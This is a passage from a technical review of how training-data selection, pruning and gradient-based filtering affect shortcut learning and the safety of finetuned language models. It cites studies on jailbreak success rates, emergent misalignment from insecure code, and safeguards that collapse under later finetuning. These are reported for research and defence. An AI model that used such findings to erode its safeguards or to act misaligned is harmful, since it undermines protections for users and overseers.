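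Hard subsets contain more conflicting examples than random ones, and the examples within each group are also more difficult. To separate these two effects, the researchers fixed the number of examples from each group and then chose them either at random, from the hardest, or from the easiest. All three subsets therefore had the same bias level, so any difference in performance must have come from difficulty. In very small subsets of Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, the hardest examples gave no better results than random ones, and sometimes worse.

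Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), who introduced EL2N in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, had also seen accuracy drop sharply when they pruned heavily. They suggested that the hardest examples cover too little of the data, and their results improved when they left out the highest-scoring ones. Dharmasiri and colleagues similarly excluded the top 3% and got better worst-group accuracy from hard subsets of 2% and 5% on Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, although the bias level rose.

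These results suggest that counting conflicting examples is not enough to audit safety data. The hard 5% of Waterbirds contained more conflicting examples than a random 5%, but training on it produced a worse model.

### Pruning away whole classes

Pruning can also remove a whole category of examples. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared pruning methods by their accuracy on each class. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples on which the model's confidence varied most during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it had arguably the best average accuracy with one common network. But when it kept 10% of the data, it discarded some classes entirely, and it tended to prune most heavily from classes that were already difficult for the model to classify.

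Vysogorets and colleagues used a simple model to show why equally large classes can have unequal error rates. In the model, two such classes lie on a line, one spread narrowly around −1 and the other twice as widely around 1. The dividing point with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. If random pruning leaves half as many examples of the narrow class as of the wide one, the best dividing point moves and both error rates become 9.1%.

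If the pruning rule instead removes the examples closest to each class's center, it also removes more of the narrow class. But the classifier's dividing point hardly moves, because all the examples near the boundary remain.

DRoP sets a quota for each class in proportion to its error rate and fills it with randomly chosen examples. A class with 60% accuracy keeps four times as large a share of its examples as a class with 90%. Training on half of CIFAR-100 chosen this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% on the full dataset to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Both this experiment and the comparison of group-balanced subsets indicate that it matters which examples represent a group, as well as how many.

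### Hard examples that teach the shortcut

Keeping hard examples can also make a network more likely to learn a shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that networks learn a shortcut mainly from examples in which the core feature is hard to recognize. After measuring the difficulty of CIFAR-10 images, they drew a line through 100 training images of one class, or 0.2% of the training set. When the marked images were the hardest in their class, the trained network assigned almost every test image from another class to that class if it had the line, but it made almost none of these mistakes when the marked images were the easiest.

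In the easy case, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped, because the objects in those images were clear enough to predict the labels without it. In the hard case, the network still had errors that the line helped reduce.

They repeated the experiment with text from MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. After removing all examples with negation words, they added "never" to 100 contradictions out of 191,504 training examples. Worst-group accuracy on other sentences ending in "never" was 67.42% without this change, 55.22% when "never" was added to the easiest contradictions and 1.04% when it was added to the hardest.

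One remedy is to remove the hardest examples. In a test on CelebA, where half the male training images and none of the female ones showed eyeglasses, removing a small share of the hardest images greatly reduced errors on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the easiest images of men with glasses did not help.

That advice contradicts the Waterbirds results, where keeping hard examples was better. The results differ because the shortcuts differ in strength. A weak shortcut barely changes how difficult an example looks, so the hardest examples include some where the shortcut agrees with the label, and these teach the model to use it. When the shortcut is strong, examples that agree with it look easy. The hardest examples then mostly conflict with the shortcut, and removing them would discard the evidence against it. For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels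 and removed hard examples only from groups where the shortcut agrees with the label. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%.

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot tell which case applies. If a few safety examples describe a subtle danger and also contain a stock apology, they might, by analogy, teach the model to rely on the apology more than hundreds of plain refusals to help build a bomb would. Nobody has tested this in safety finetuning.

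### Rare shortcuts and late deletion

A network can learn a shortcut from even a few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a visual pattern to a few images of one class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000. They measured how often adding the pattern to test images raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points. With a strong pattern of random noise, one to three marked training images were enough to clearly increase this rate. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a standard test would have missed the shortcut.

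This seems to conflict with the finding that 100 easy images taught almost nothing, but Yang and colleagues counted shifts in probability, while Mulchandani and Kim counted outright mistakes. The noise pattern also covered the whole image. Smaller patterns had weaker effects, and some networks barely learned them.

Yang and colleagues then tried two ways to remove the shortcut from trained networks. One was to train them for another 70 passes through the data without the marked images. The other was to use influence functions to estimate the parameters the networks would have had if trained without those images. Neither method noticeably reduced the effect.

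This result concerns deletion after training. Networks that had never seen marked images showed a much weaker effect, so removing the images before training from scratch should still work. For safety finetuning, the result suggests that a developer who finds a shortcut should return to the model as it was before finetuning instead of continuing with cleaner data. The failure of the influence estimate also suggests that first-order scores may not accurately predict the effect of removing a group of examples.

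### From difficulty to gradient alignment

Difficulty and gradient alignment are related through the length of the gradient, which affects the dot product but not the cosine. Paul and colleagues proved that a single training step on an example can change the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the first example's gradient. They also found that EL2N approximates this length after a few passes of training. A difficulty score therefore indicates how large an example's effect could be, while the cosine determines whether that effect helps or harms the target.

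Selection by difficulty ignores gradient direction, but a plain dot product depends on it, so we can't infer from Waterbirds that a dot product favors conflicting examples just because their gradients are large. If every target example agrees with the shortcut, a hard conflicting candidate may have a large negative dot product and rank at the bottom. A hard agreeing candidate may rank near the top, and Mulchandani and Kim's results suggest that such examples are especially effective at making a model learn a shortcut. In language models, short responses also have large gradients, so gradient size does not measure difficulty alone.

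Influence functions can be corrected for size much as the dot product can. *RelatIF* (2020) divides an example's influence by how much the example changes the model, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes a version that scales every gradient to the same length.

When gradient size doesn't affect the ranking, the top-ranked examples tend to look like the target. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that influence functions often returned outliers or high-loss images, while gradient cosine returned visually similar ones. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), the top unnormalized matches for a handwritten 5 could include a mislabelled digit, but after normalization the top three were 5s in a similar style.

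Cosine selection also favors typical examples in the two-feature classifier. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, a typical agreeing candidate has a cosine of 1 with an agreeing target. The cosine falls to 0.90 if the candidate's core feature is only a fifth as strong, and to −0.38 if the candidate conflicts. Cosine selection with a typical target set may therefore behave somewhat like keeping easy examples, the rule that did worse than random selection on nine of ten datasets. This is an inference, because the image studies retrieved matches for individual test images but did not train models on them. Cosine selection favors candidates that are typical of the target set, so a target set full of conflicting examples should have the opposite effect.

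### The nearest direct test

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, came closest to testing gradient alignment on labelled shortcuts. They used gradients to find training examples that harmed the worst-performing groups in a separate validation set, then removed those examples and retrained. For a training example zᵢ and a validation example z, their score is

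τᵢ(z) = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ g(zⱼ) g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

Here g is a gradient of the model's output, reduced to fewer dimensions by random projection, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label of zᵢ. Without the inverse matrix, the formula would be a dot product that gives more weight to harder examples, where pᵢ is lower.

The researchers averaged the scores within each validation group and gave each group a weight proportional to e raised to its loss. If two groups had losses of 2 and 0.1, the first would receive 87% of the weight. They then removed every training example with a negative total.

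Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.9% to 87.2% on Waterbirds, from 67.2% to 76.0% on MultiNLI and from 45.9% to 90.0% on CelebA hair color. The method succeeded on two of the datasets where keeping hard examples had failed. The figures from these studies are not directly comparable, though, because the studies trained their models differently and removed different amounts of data.

This is good evidence that gradients can identify the examples behind a shortcut when the target set gives enough weight to cases where the shortcut fails. In the two-feature classifier, such a target set corresponds to a negative m, which ranks conflicting candidates first. A target set of twenty apologetic refusals would make m positive and rank them last. Jain and colleagues did not test a target set that contained the shortcut. They also averaged their scores over 100 models, far more than a developer would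 train to select finetuning data.

No published experiment appears to have tested the reverse case. A simple test could use Waterbirds with a target set in which every bird is on its usual background. Researchers could rank the training images by gradient dot product and by cosine, keep the top 5% of each ranking, and compare each subset with a random 5% on worst-group accuracy and the number of conflicting images. Based on the two-feature classifier, both rankings should leave out nearly all the waterbirds on land.

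## Does safe behavior hold outside the target examples?

No published study appears to select data by gradient, label incidental features in advance and test safety in new situations. Jain and colleagues used gradients and labelled shortcuts but trained ordinary classifiers. Reddy and colleagues used gradients and tested the resulting language models against jailbreaks, but looked for incidental features only after filtering. The evidence is therefore partial, and the first question is whether a gradient selector improves performance on new examples of the same task.

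### Lower loss does not always mean better performance

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* tested this on five benchmarks covering reasoning, coding, mathematics, multilingual reading and academic knowledge. The target sets held between 8 and 81 examples, and the test questions came from the same benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked about 198,000 candidate training examples by gradient similarity to the target set, using LESS scores and round-robin selection. They then split the ranking into ten bands and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band.

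On all five benchmarks, loss on the target set rose with gradient distance. Distance based on hidden states or a separate text-embedding model predicted loss poorly, and with each of these methods, the farthest band of candidates gave the lowest loss on at least one benchmark.

Gradient distance also tracked test performance on four of the five benchmarks, but low loss on the target set did not reliably identify the best selection. The band closest by text embeddings beat the band closest by gradients on four benchmarks, despite a much higher target-set loss. When the closest gradient band was split into ten smaller ones, loss still rose with distance, but test performance hardly changed. With two newer models, the link between distance and performance was weaker on some benchmarks.

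One possible reason is that loss depends on the exact wording of the target answers, while a benchmark usually checks only whether the answer is right. Example length may also matter. On every benchmark, the gradient method selected shorter examples than the other two methods, and the researchers suspect that longer examples helped those two at larger budgets.

The advantage over random selection also depended on the budget, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 examples. Gradient selection with round-robin did best on three benchmarks, but its gains generally shrank as the budget grew, and random subsets often matched or beat many of the selection methods. With a newer candidate pool, selection based on hidden states or text embeddings matched or beat gradient selection on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

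These were favorable conditions, because the target and test examples came from the same benchmark.

### Distances that selection cannot change

The researchers also proved an upper bound on test loss. It uses the *1-Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance the examples in one dataset would have to move to turn it into another. Let S be the selected set, Q the target set, T the test data and W the distance between two datasets. With high probability,

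test loss ≤ W(S, Q) + W(Q, T) + training loss + sampling error + λ

where λ is small if some subset of the pool could train a model that does well on S, Q and T at once. The proof takes a known result about using a model on a different dataset, applies it from S to Q and again from Q to T, and adds the two inequalities.

A selector can reduce W(S, Q) by choosing examples closer to the target set, and its choice also affects the training loss and λ. It cannot reduce W(Q, T), the distance between the target set and deployment, so that distance remains if the target set is a poor sample of deployment.

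Reducing W(S, Q) can make the selected set less like deployment. Suppose refusals differ only in whether they open with a stock apology, and the distance between the two kinds is 1. All twenty target refusals open with one, but only 40% of good refusals in deployment do, so W(Q, T) is 0.6.

| Share of selected refusals that apologize | W(S, Q) | W(S, Q) + W(Q, T) | Actual distance from deployment, W(S, T) |
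|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

A selector that minimizes the bound would choose the all-apology set, although the other set matches deployment exactly. The bound holds for both sets but is much looser for the better one.

The theorem also needs conditions that language models don't meet. It covers losses based on the numerical difference between a prediction and the right answer, whereas language models train on the negative logarithm of a probability. The required size of the target set also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. A guarantee that holds with 90% probability would need more than 4 quadrillion examples times a constant in ten dimensions, and LESS uses 8,192. The bound can therefore show which distances matter, but it can't predict the loss of a real model.

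A second theorem limits how much better the closest possible subset can be than a random sample of the same size B. The main term in this limit that depends on B is proportional to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With 8,192 dimensions, raising B from 500 to 10,000 lowers the term by only 0.04%, so the theorem does not explain why random selection caught up so quickly. The researchers note that gradients may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. With ten dimensions, the same increase would lower the term by 26%.

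### SafeTulu's results on two jailbreak tests

The strongest evidence that gradient selection can improve safety in new situations comes from Reddy and colleagues, who filtered Tulu 3 to make *SafeTulu*. They took their target set from SafeRLHF, a public collection of safe and unsafe responses, but tested the trained models on requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. They attacked the models with GCG and the newer ActorBreaker, which is usually harder to resist.

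They compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three other ways of removing 20% of it: removing examples at random, removing those a language model judged least safe based on their text, and choosing which to remove with He and colleagues' two-sided gradient score. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model and attack | Full data | Random removal | Judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
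|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B, GCG | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GCG | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B, GCG | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GCG | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, ActorBreaker | 43.0% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ActorBreaker | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
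| Olmo 2 1B, ActorBreaker | 47.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ActorBreaker | 41.7% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 37.7% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every row. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 22%, which is a relative figure. For Qwen, the rate under GCG fell by 10.7 percentage points, or 22% of its original value.

The gains under ActorBreaker were smaller, at 3 to 7 points, and more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the standard error for Qwen trained on the full data, for example, was 4.4 points. The consistent direction across four models is better evidence than any single comparison. The filter also worked for models from other families, although all the gradients came from a small Qwen model.

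The models do not seem to have become harder to attack simply by refusing more. On ORBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, the rate barely changed for Qwen (65.3% to 65.1%), fell for the two Llama models, and rose slightly for Olmo (49.5% to 51.1%). However, SafeTulu was not better than every alternative on both measures. The smaller Llama refused 55.7% of harmless requests with the two-sided score and 67.1% with SafeTulu.

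Scores on six tests of knowledge, instruction following, coding, mathematics and medicine mostly stayed close to those for the full dataset. Qwen's instruction-following score rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing data at random raised it to 45.2%, so little of the gain was due to the gradient filter.

These experiments show that the benefits of a gradient filter can extend to unfamiliar requests and attacks. They do not show whether the filter also introduced new shortcuts, because no test separated the core feature from a particular incidental one. A further test could check, for example, whether the models handled harmless requests worse in the formats that the filter removed most often.

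### What the filter removed

SafeTulu's filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, but 19.4% of a similar set written in the style of GSM8K. The judge removed about 15% of each, so the gradient score evidently depended on something that the judge did not rate as unsafe.

To find out what that was, Reddy and colleagues compared the words in removed and retained examples within each part of Tulu 3. They then divided the filter's removal rate for examples with a given feature by its removal rate for the whole part. This ratio equals the feature's enrichment ratio in the removed data.

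| Part of Tulu 3 | Feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Python error message | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 |
| PersonaHub | Problem using calculus or differential equations | 0.51 |
| GSM8K-style problems | Long repeating decimal | 0.36 |
| Aya (multilingual) | English text | 1.73 |

The researchers suggest that short, direct tasks may teach a model to comply immediately. But they call these patterns suggestive and don't claim the features cause unsafe behavior. They chose the features after seeing which examples the filter had removed, and did not retrain models with only those features taken out.

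The filter also had little effect on the remaining data. The ratio for Python errors implies that it removed about 13.5% of the NuminaMath examples containing them, so the share of such examples in the retained NuminaMath data would fall by only about 6%.

The filter removed data meant to make models safe at about twice the overall rate (39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix). The judge also removed large shares of both datasets. This fits Jiao and colleagues' finding that gradient scoring can misclassify refusals as unsafe answers, but the models trained on SafeTulu still became safer.

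The kind of refusal may explain why. Reddy and colleagues published one removed and one retained example from WildJailbreak. The removed response was a one-sentence stock apology, while the retained one apologized and then offered a legal alternative. Removed examples in this part of the data were also 21% shorter than retained ones. One pair is too little evidence to show whether these examples are typical, but if they are, the filter made the remaining refusals less uniform. A developer who selects data to match twenty short apologies might get the opposite result.

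Removing more data eventually cancelled the benefit. For the smaller Llama model, the GCG attack success rate was 38.0% with the full dataset, 33.7% after the filter removed 10% of the data, 30.3% after it removed 20% and 39.0% after it removed 40%. Reddy and colleagues think that the filter begins to remove data that supports safety. They did not report what it removed at 40%, so this explanation is untested.

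### Linking insecure code to other harmful behavior

Gradients can sometimes connect training examples to harmful behavior that looks nothing like them. Reddy and colleagues tested this on two models that showed emergent misalignment after finetuning on insecure code. The target set for each model was its harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The candidates were 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code.

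The AUC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones was 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model. The insecure code and the harmful answers shared little wording or subject matter, so a selector that responded only to surface features would have been unlikely to produce the Mistral result.

But the models had already been trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, so part of the difference may come from familiarity with the insecure code. Before this finetuning, the AUC was only 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. A developer who screened the data with the original Mistral model would have been slightly more likely to flag secure code than insecure code.

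The result also depended on which model calculated the gradients. When the finetuned Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning that it usually ranked the secure example higher. The finetuned Mistral model still reached an AUC of 0.832 with Qwen's answers. Gradient alignment can help explain misbehavior after it appears, but these tests give little reason to expect that it would have prevented this case.

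### Performance on tasks other than the target

Selecting data for one task can make a model worse at others. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared LESS with their own selector, which matches patterns of activity inside the model. They used each method to choose 10% of about 52,000 instruction examples and trained Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table shows how the models trained on LESS selections did on five tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and XQuAD, like TydiQA, tests reading in several languages.

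| Training data | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TydiQA | XQuAD | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 47.1 | 21.4 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 39.2 |
| LESS with MMLU as target | 48.1 | 24.5 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 38.2 |
| LESS with TydiQA as target | 44.7 | 22.2 | 45.2 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| LESS with BBH as target | 46.9 | 23.8 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 39.7 |

With MMLU as the target, LESS improved results on both knowledge tests but did worse than random selection on the other three. With TydiQA as the target, it improved results on both multilingual tests but lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. The gains therefore carried over to a similar test, while some unrelated abilities got worse. Data selected for BBH beat random selection on every test except MMLU, and gave a better TydiQA score than the data selected for TydiQA.

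Chen and colleagues attribute LESS's losses to overfitting to the target set. That explanation may be too strong, since most of the losses were about one point and the table has no margins of error. Averaged over the five tests, LESS targeting MMLU still scored slightly higher than random selection. The experiment included no safety tests, so it shows only that a gradient selector can improve the target task at some cost to other tasks.

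### When a shortcut appears in 90% of the data

How much harm a shortcut does depends on what it teaches the model to do. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added known patterns to either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested the models on a wider range of questions. They did not use a data selector, but one that greatly over-sampled an incidental feature would change the data in a similar way. The table shows accuracy after supervised finetuning, averaged over three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

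| Pattern in the correct training answers | 10% of data | 90% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: contains a particular word | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| Reading: contains a date | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Reading: comes from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% | 32.0% |
| Reading: is "no answer" | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Mathematics: contains a particular word | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics: is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% |

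Training on extra words and dates barely reduced accuracy, probably because a model can add them and still answer correctly. The models may therefore have learned to add unnecessary dates without it showing up in these tests. But training mostly on "no answer" left the models unable to answer most questions. The largest model was no better protected, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0%.

The "no answer" case is the closest to safety finetuning because a model that learns to withhold too many answers will refuse harmless requests. It is also extreme, since the pattern replaces the correct behavior instead of accompanying it. A stock apology before a well-reasoned refusal may be more like the added date.

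The training method also mattered, so results from one method may not apply to another. Shuieh and colleagues tested DPO and KTO, which learn from rejected answers as well as correct ones. In the "no answer" case, accuracy fell from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO and from 30.7% to 20.0% with KTO. Both were less accurate than supervised finetuning at the 10% level but more accurate at the 90% level.

### How long the safeguards last

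Safe behavior may also have to survive further training, such as when a customer finetunes the model. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safeguards tended to be less durable when the safety data resembled the later training data. They measured similarity with hidden states instead of gradients.

The researchers started with about 7,700 harmful requests paired with safe responses. For each task they would later finetune on, they chose the 5,000 pairs most similar to the task's data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. They safety-trained Llama 2 7B on each set and then finetuned it on the task. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

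| Later training | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Alpaca instructions | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca with some safety examples added | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 100 harmless lists | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

The gap was largest, at about 10 points, when the researchers mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. It was 5 points without those examples, and the order reversed when the training data was openly harmful. After ordinary Alpaca finetuning, the model trained on all 7,700 safety pairs gave harmful responses 32.3% of the time, a lower rate than with any of the smaller sets.

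Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safeguards built on a narrow range of data are easier to overwrite. If so, a gradient selector could make safeguards less durable by filling the safety data with near-copies of a few target examples, but the experiment did not vary how narrow the safety data was. The risk would be hard to see immediately after safety training, when all three models in the table gave harmful responses about 7% of the time. They differed only after further training on other data.

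## What does econometric selection theory add?

Econometrics has a formula for how far a selection rule shifts an estimate, and conditions under which a researcher can undo the shift. Economists developed both for survey data, so applying them to gradient selectors is an analogy, and parts of the analogy fail. It still shows how ranking by gradient can distort what a model learns even when the target set is a fair sample.

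### Wages of people who work

Suppose an economist wants to know how education affects the hourly wages that employers would offer women. A survey records wages only for women with jobs, who may have had better offers than other women with the same education. Heckman's best-known model, published in 1979, describes this with two equations. Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2024), in *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, give a modern version, which in simpler notation is

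wage offer: yᵢ = xᵢβ + εᵢ

selection: person i works if wᵢγ + uᵢ > 0

Here x contains the features that affect the offer, such as education, and w contains those that affect whether the person works, such as education and having young children. The weights on these features are β and γ. The errors ε and u cover everything missing from the data, and Heckman assumed they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Ambition, for example, might raise both a woman's wage offer and her chance of working, which would make ρ positive.

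Let σ be the standard deviation of ε, and let u have a standard deviation of 1. The average wage among people who work is then

E(y | works) = xβ + ρσ λ(wγ), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of c. Their ratio λ, the *inverse Mills ratio*, falls as a person becomes more likely to work. It is 1.53 for someone with a 16% chance of working, 0.80 at 50% and 0.29 at 84%.

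An ordinary regression on workers' wages omits the last term, so other features can act as proxies for it. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, σ is $8, and having young children lowers the chance of working from 84% to 50% without affecting wage offers. Among working women with the same education, those with young children would earn about $2.04 an hour more on average. In the regression, young children would therefore predict higher pay, although the link exists only among women who work.

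Heckman's remedy has two steps. The economist first uses everyone in the survey, working or not, to estimate how each feature affects the chance of working, and calculates λ for each worker from those estimates. The economist then regresses workers' wages on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. If ρ is zero, the λ term disappears and the ordinary regression is adequate.

### Selection on inputs and selection on outcomes

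In finetuning data, the input x is the request and the outcome y is the response. Let s = 1 mean that the selector keeps an example. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the economists' problem into machine learning and showed that much depends on whether selection still depends on y once x is known. If it doesn't, then

P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x)

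The selected data may contain too many requests of some kinds, but the responses to each kind are typical of the pool. A model that estimates P(y | x) directly, such as logistic regression, therefore approaches the right answer as the data grows, as long as every kind of request has some chance of selection.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira reached the same result in 2000 by looking at the loss. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose some setting θ* of the parameters gives the true probability of every response. Then the average negative log-probability for each input is lowest at θ*, and so is any weighted average over inputs. Over-sampling some inputs therefore does not move the best setting.

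The argument requires a *correctly specified* model, meaning one that can express the true relationship. A straight line can't express y = x², so its slope depends on which inputs it is fitted to. The slope is 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2.

*Truncated Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2020) illustrates how selecting data by outcome can bias the fitted line even when the model is correctly specified. Suppose y equals x plus standard normal noise, and a dataset keeps only positive values of y. At x = 2, nearly all examples survive, and their average outcome is 2.06. At x = −2, only examples with unusually large noise survive, and their average is 0.37. Without the selection, the averages would differ by 4, but here they differ by about 1.7, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct this.

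Zadrozny treats selection on the label alone as a milder case, because it changes only how common each label is and existing methods can correct for it. It could still matter for safety if left uncorrected. If a selector keeps refusals ten times as often as other responses, whatever the request, the odds of a refusal are ten times as high in the selected data as in the pool. This raises the refusal rate from 99% to 99.9% for a kind of request that the pool almost always refuses, but from 10% to 53% for a borderline kind.

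Zadrozny also tested several classifiers on a standard dataset, making people under 30 nine times as likely to be selected as older people. With logistic regression, the gap in error rate between training on biased and unbiased data shrank as the datasets grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, made more errors as its biased dataset grew. With a soft-margin support vector machine, which tolerates some training errors, a gap remained. So even selection on inputs is harmless only for some learning methods.

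This distinction helps explain shortcuts. Selection can change the relationship between the label and one feature, as it did with the alarming word in the earlier two-feature classifier. It couldn't change the relationship between the label and the complete request in that example, because whether a request is harmful fully determines the right decision. Zadrozny makes a similar point about decision trees, which split the data on one feature at a time.

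### Ranking by gradient depends on the response

A gradient selector does not select on inputs alone. In linear regression with the loss ½(y − xθ)², an example's gradient is −(y − xθ)x, which is its *residual* (the actual outcome minus the predicted one) times its features, with the sign reversed. If r and r′ are the residuals of a candidate and a target example, their dot product is

score = r r′ (x · x′)

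Two candidates with the same features can therefore land at opposite ends of the ranking. If r′ and x · x′ are both 1, a candidate whose outcome is two units above the prediction scores 2, and one whose outcome is two units below it scores −2. The selector keeps high outcomes and rejects low ones, the kind of selection Heckman's model describes.

The final layer of a language model has the same structure. For each token, the residual is a list with one entry for every possible next token. The entry for the token that actually came next is one minus the model's probability for it, and every other entry is minus the model's probability for that token. The dot product of two final-layer gradients is the dot product of the residuals times the dot product of the hidden states. If "Sorry" comes next in both texts and the model gave it a probability of 0.1 in each, the residuals' dot product is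 at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the next tokens differ, it is usually close to zero or negative. A candidate therefore scores higher when it contains the same unexpected word as the target text in a similar context. LESS uses gradients from other layers, where the formula is more complicated, but those gradients are also computed from the residual at the output.

The simplest case has no features. Suppose the outcomes in the pool follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's only parameter is its estimate of the mean, which is already correct. If the target residual is positive, the score ranks candidates by their outcomes, from highest to lowest. The table shows what the model would learn if it trained on the selected outcomes until its loss stopped falling.

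| Share of the pool kept | Shift in the estimated mean | Standard deviation of the selected outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The shifts are inverse Mills ratios, as in Heckman's formula with σ = 1 and ρ = 1. Here ρ = 1 because the outcome's error completely determines selection. The selected outcomes also vary less than those in the pool, so a model that estimated their spread would be too confident.

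The size of the target residual has no effect on these figures. A residual of 0.01 produces the same ranking as one of 3, and so the same shift of 2.06 with a 5% budget. Even a fair target set creates this problem. The average of twenty outcomes drawn at random from the pool will typically miss the true mean by about 0.22. Training on those twenty examples would move the estimate by about that much, but using them to select the top 5% of the pool could move it about nine times as far. The score estimates which examples would help over one small step and doesn't indicate when to stop.

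Several things would make the shift smaller in practice. A short training run would produce only part of it. The score also depends on more than any one residual, and the shift in a residual is proportional to its correlation with the score, so a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the shift from 2.06 to 0.62. With only one parameter, a cosine score is 1 for every candidate above the mean and −1 for every candidate below it. A cosine selector would therefore choose at random from the upper half, and the expected shift would stay at 0.80 for any budget up to 50%. Removing the top 20%, as a filter would, shifts the mean by only 0.35 in the other direction.

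### How selection links unrelated features

Selection can also create a relationship between two features that were independent in the pool. Suppose a pool contains 400 responses, with 100 for each combination of two features, refusing because of harm and apologizing. A selector gives one point for each feature and keeps every response with at least one point.

| | Apologizes | Does not apologize |
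|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of harm | Keeps 100 of 100 | Keeps 100 of 100 |
| Does not refuse because of harm | Keeps 100 of 100 | Keeps 0 of 100 |

In the pool, half of the refusals and half of the non-refusals contain an apology. In the selected data, half of the refusals still contain one, but all of the non-refusals do. A model trained on this data could learn to apologize whenever it has no reason to refuse.

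This is *collider bias*. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and restricting the data to one value of it can make otherwise unrelated causes correlated. Here the collider is selection, which in the wage example means having a job and depends on both the wage offer and having young children. Gkatzionis and colleagues describe a similar case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when only people who had symptoms or belonged to a high-risk group could get a test. Everyone tested from outside the high-risk groups therefore had symptoms, so a study of tested people could have found that low-risk people were more likely to be ill.

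An audit has to count combinations of features, because counting one feature at a time would not reveal the problem. Apologies and refusals because of harm each rise from 50% of the pool to 67% of the selection, but the selection no longer contains any ordinary helpful answers without an apology.

For features that vary by degree, a stricter cutoff strengthens the artificial correlation. If two independent, normally distributed features count equally toward the score, their correlation is −0.47 among the top half of candidates and −0.76 among the top 5%. The sign depends on the selection rule. The correlation is negative when a high value of either feature can make up for a low value of the other. In the two-feature classifier, the score is higher when the alarming word and the label agree, so selection strengthens a positive correlation.

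### A known rule without randomness

Correcting for selection should be easier for a developer than for an economist, who has to guess why some people work and others don't. The developer has the selector's code and every candidate's score, and can read the rejected examples as well as the selected ones. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that when an algorithm selects examples at random with known probabilities, weighting each one by the inverse of its selection probability can remove the bias.

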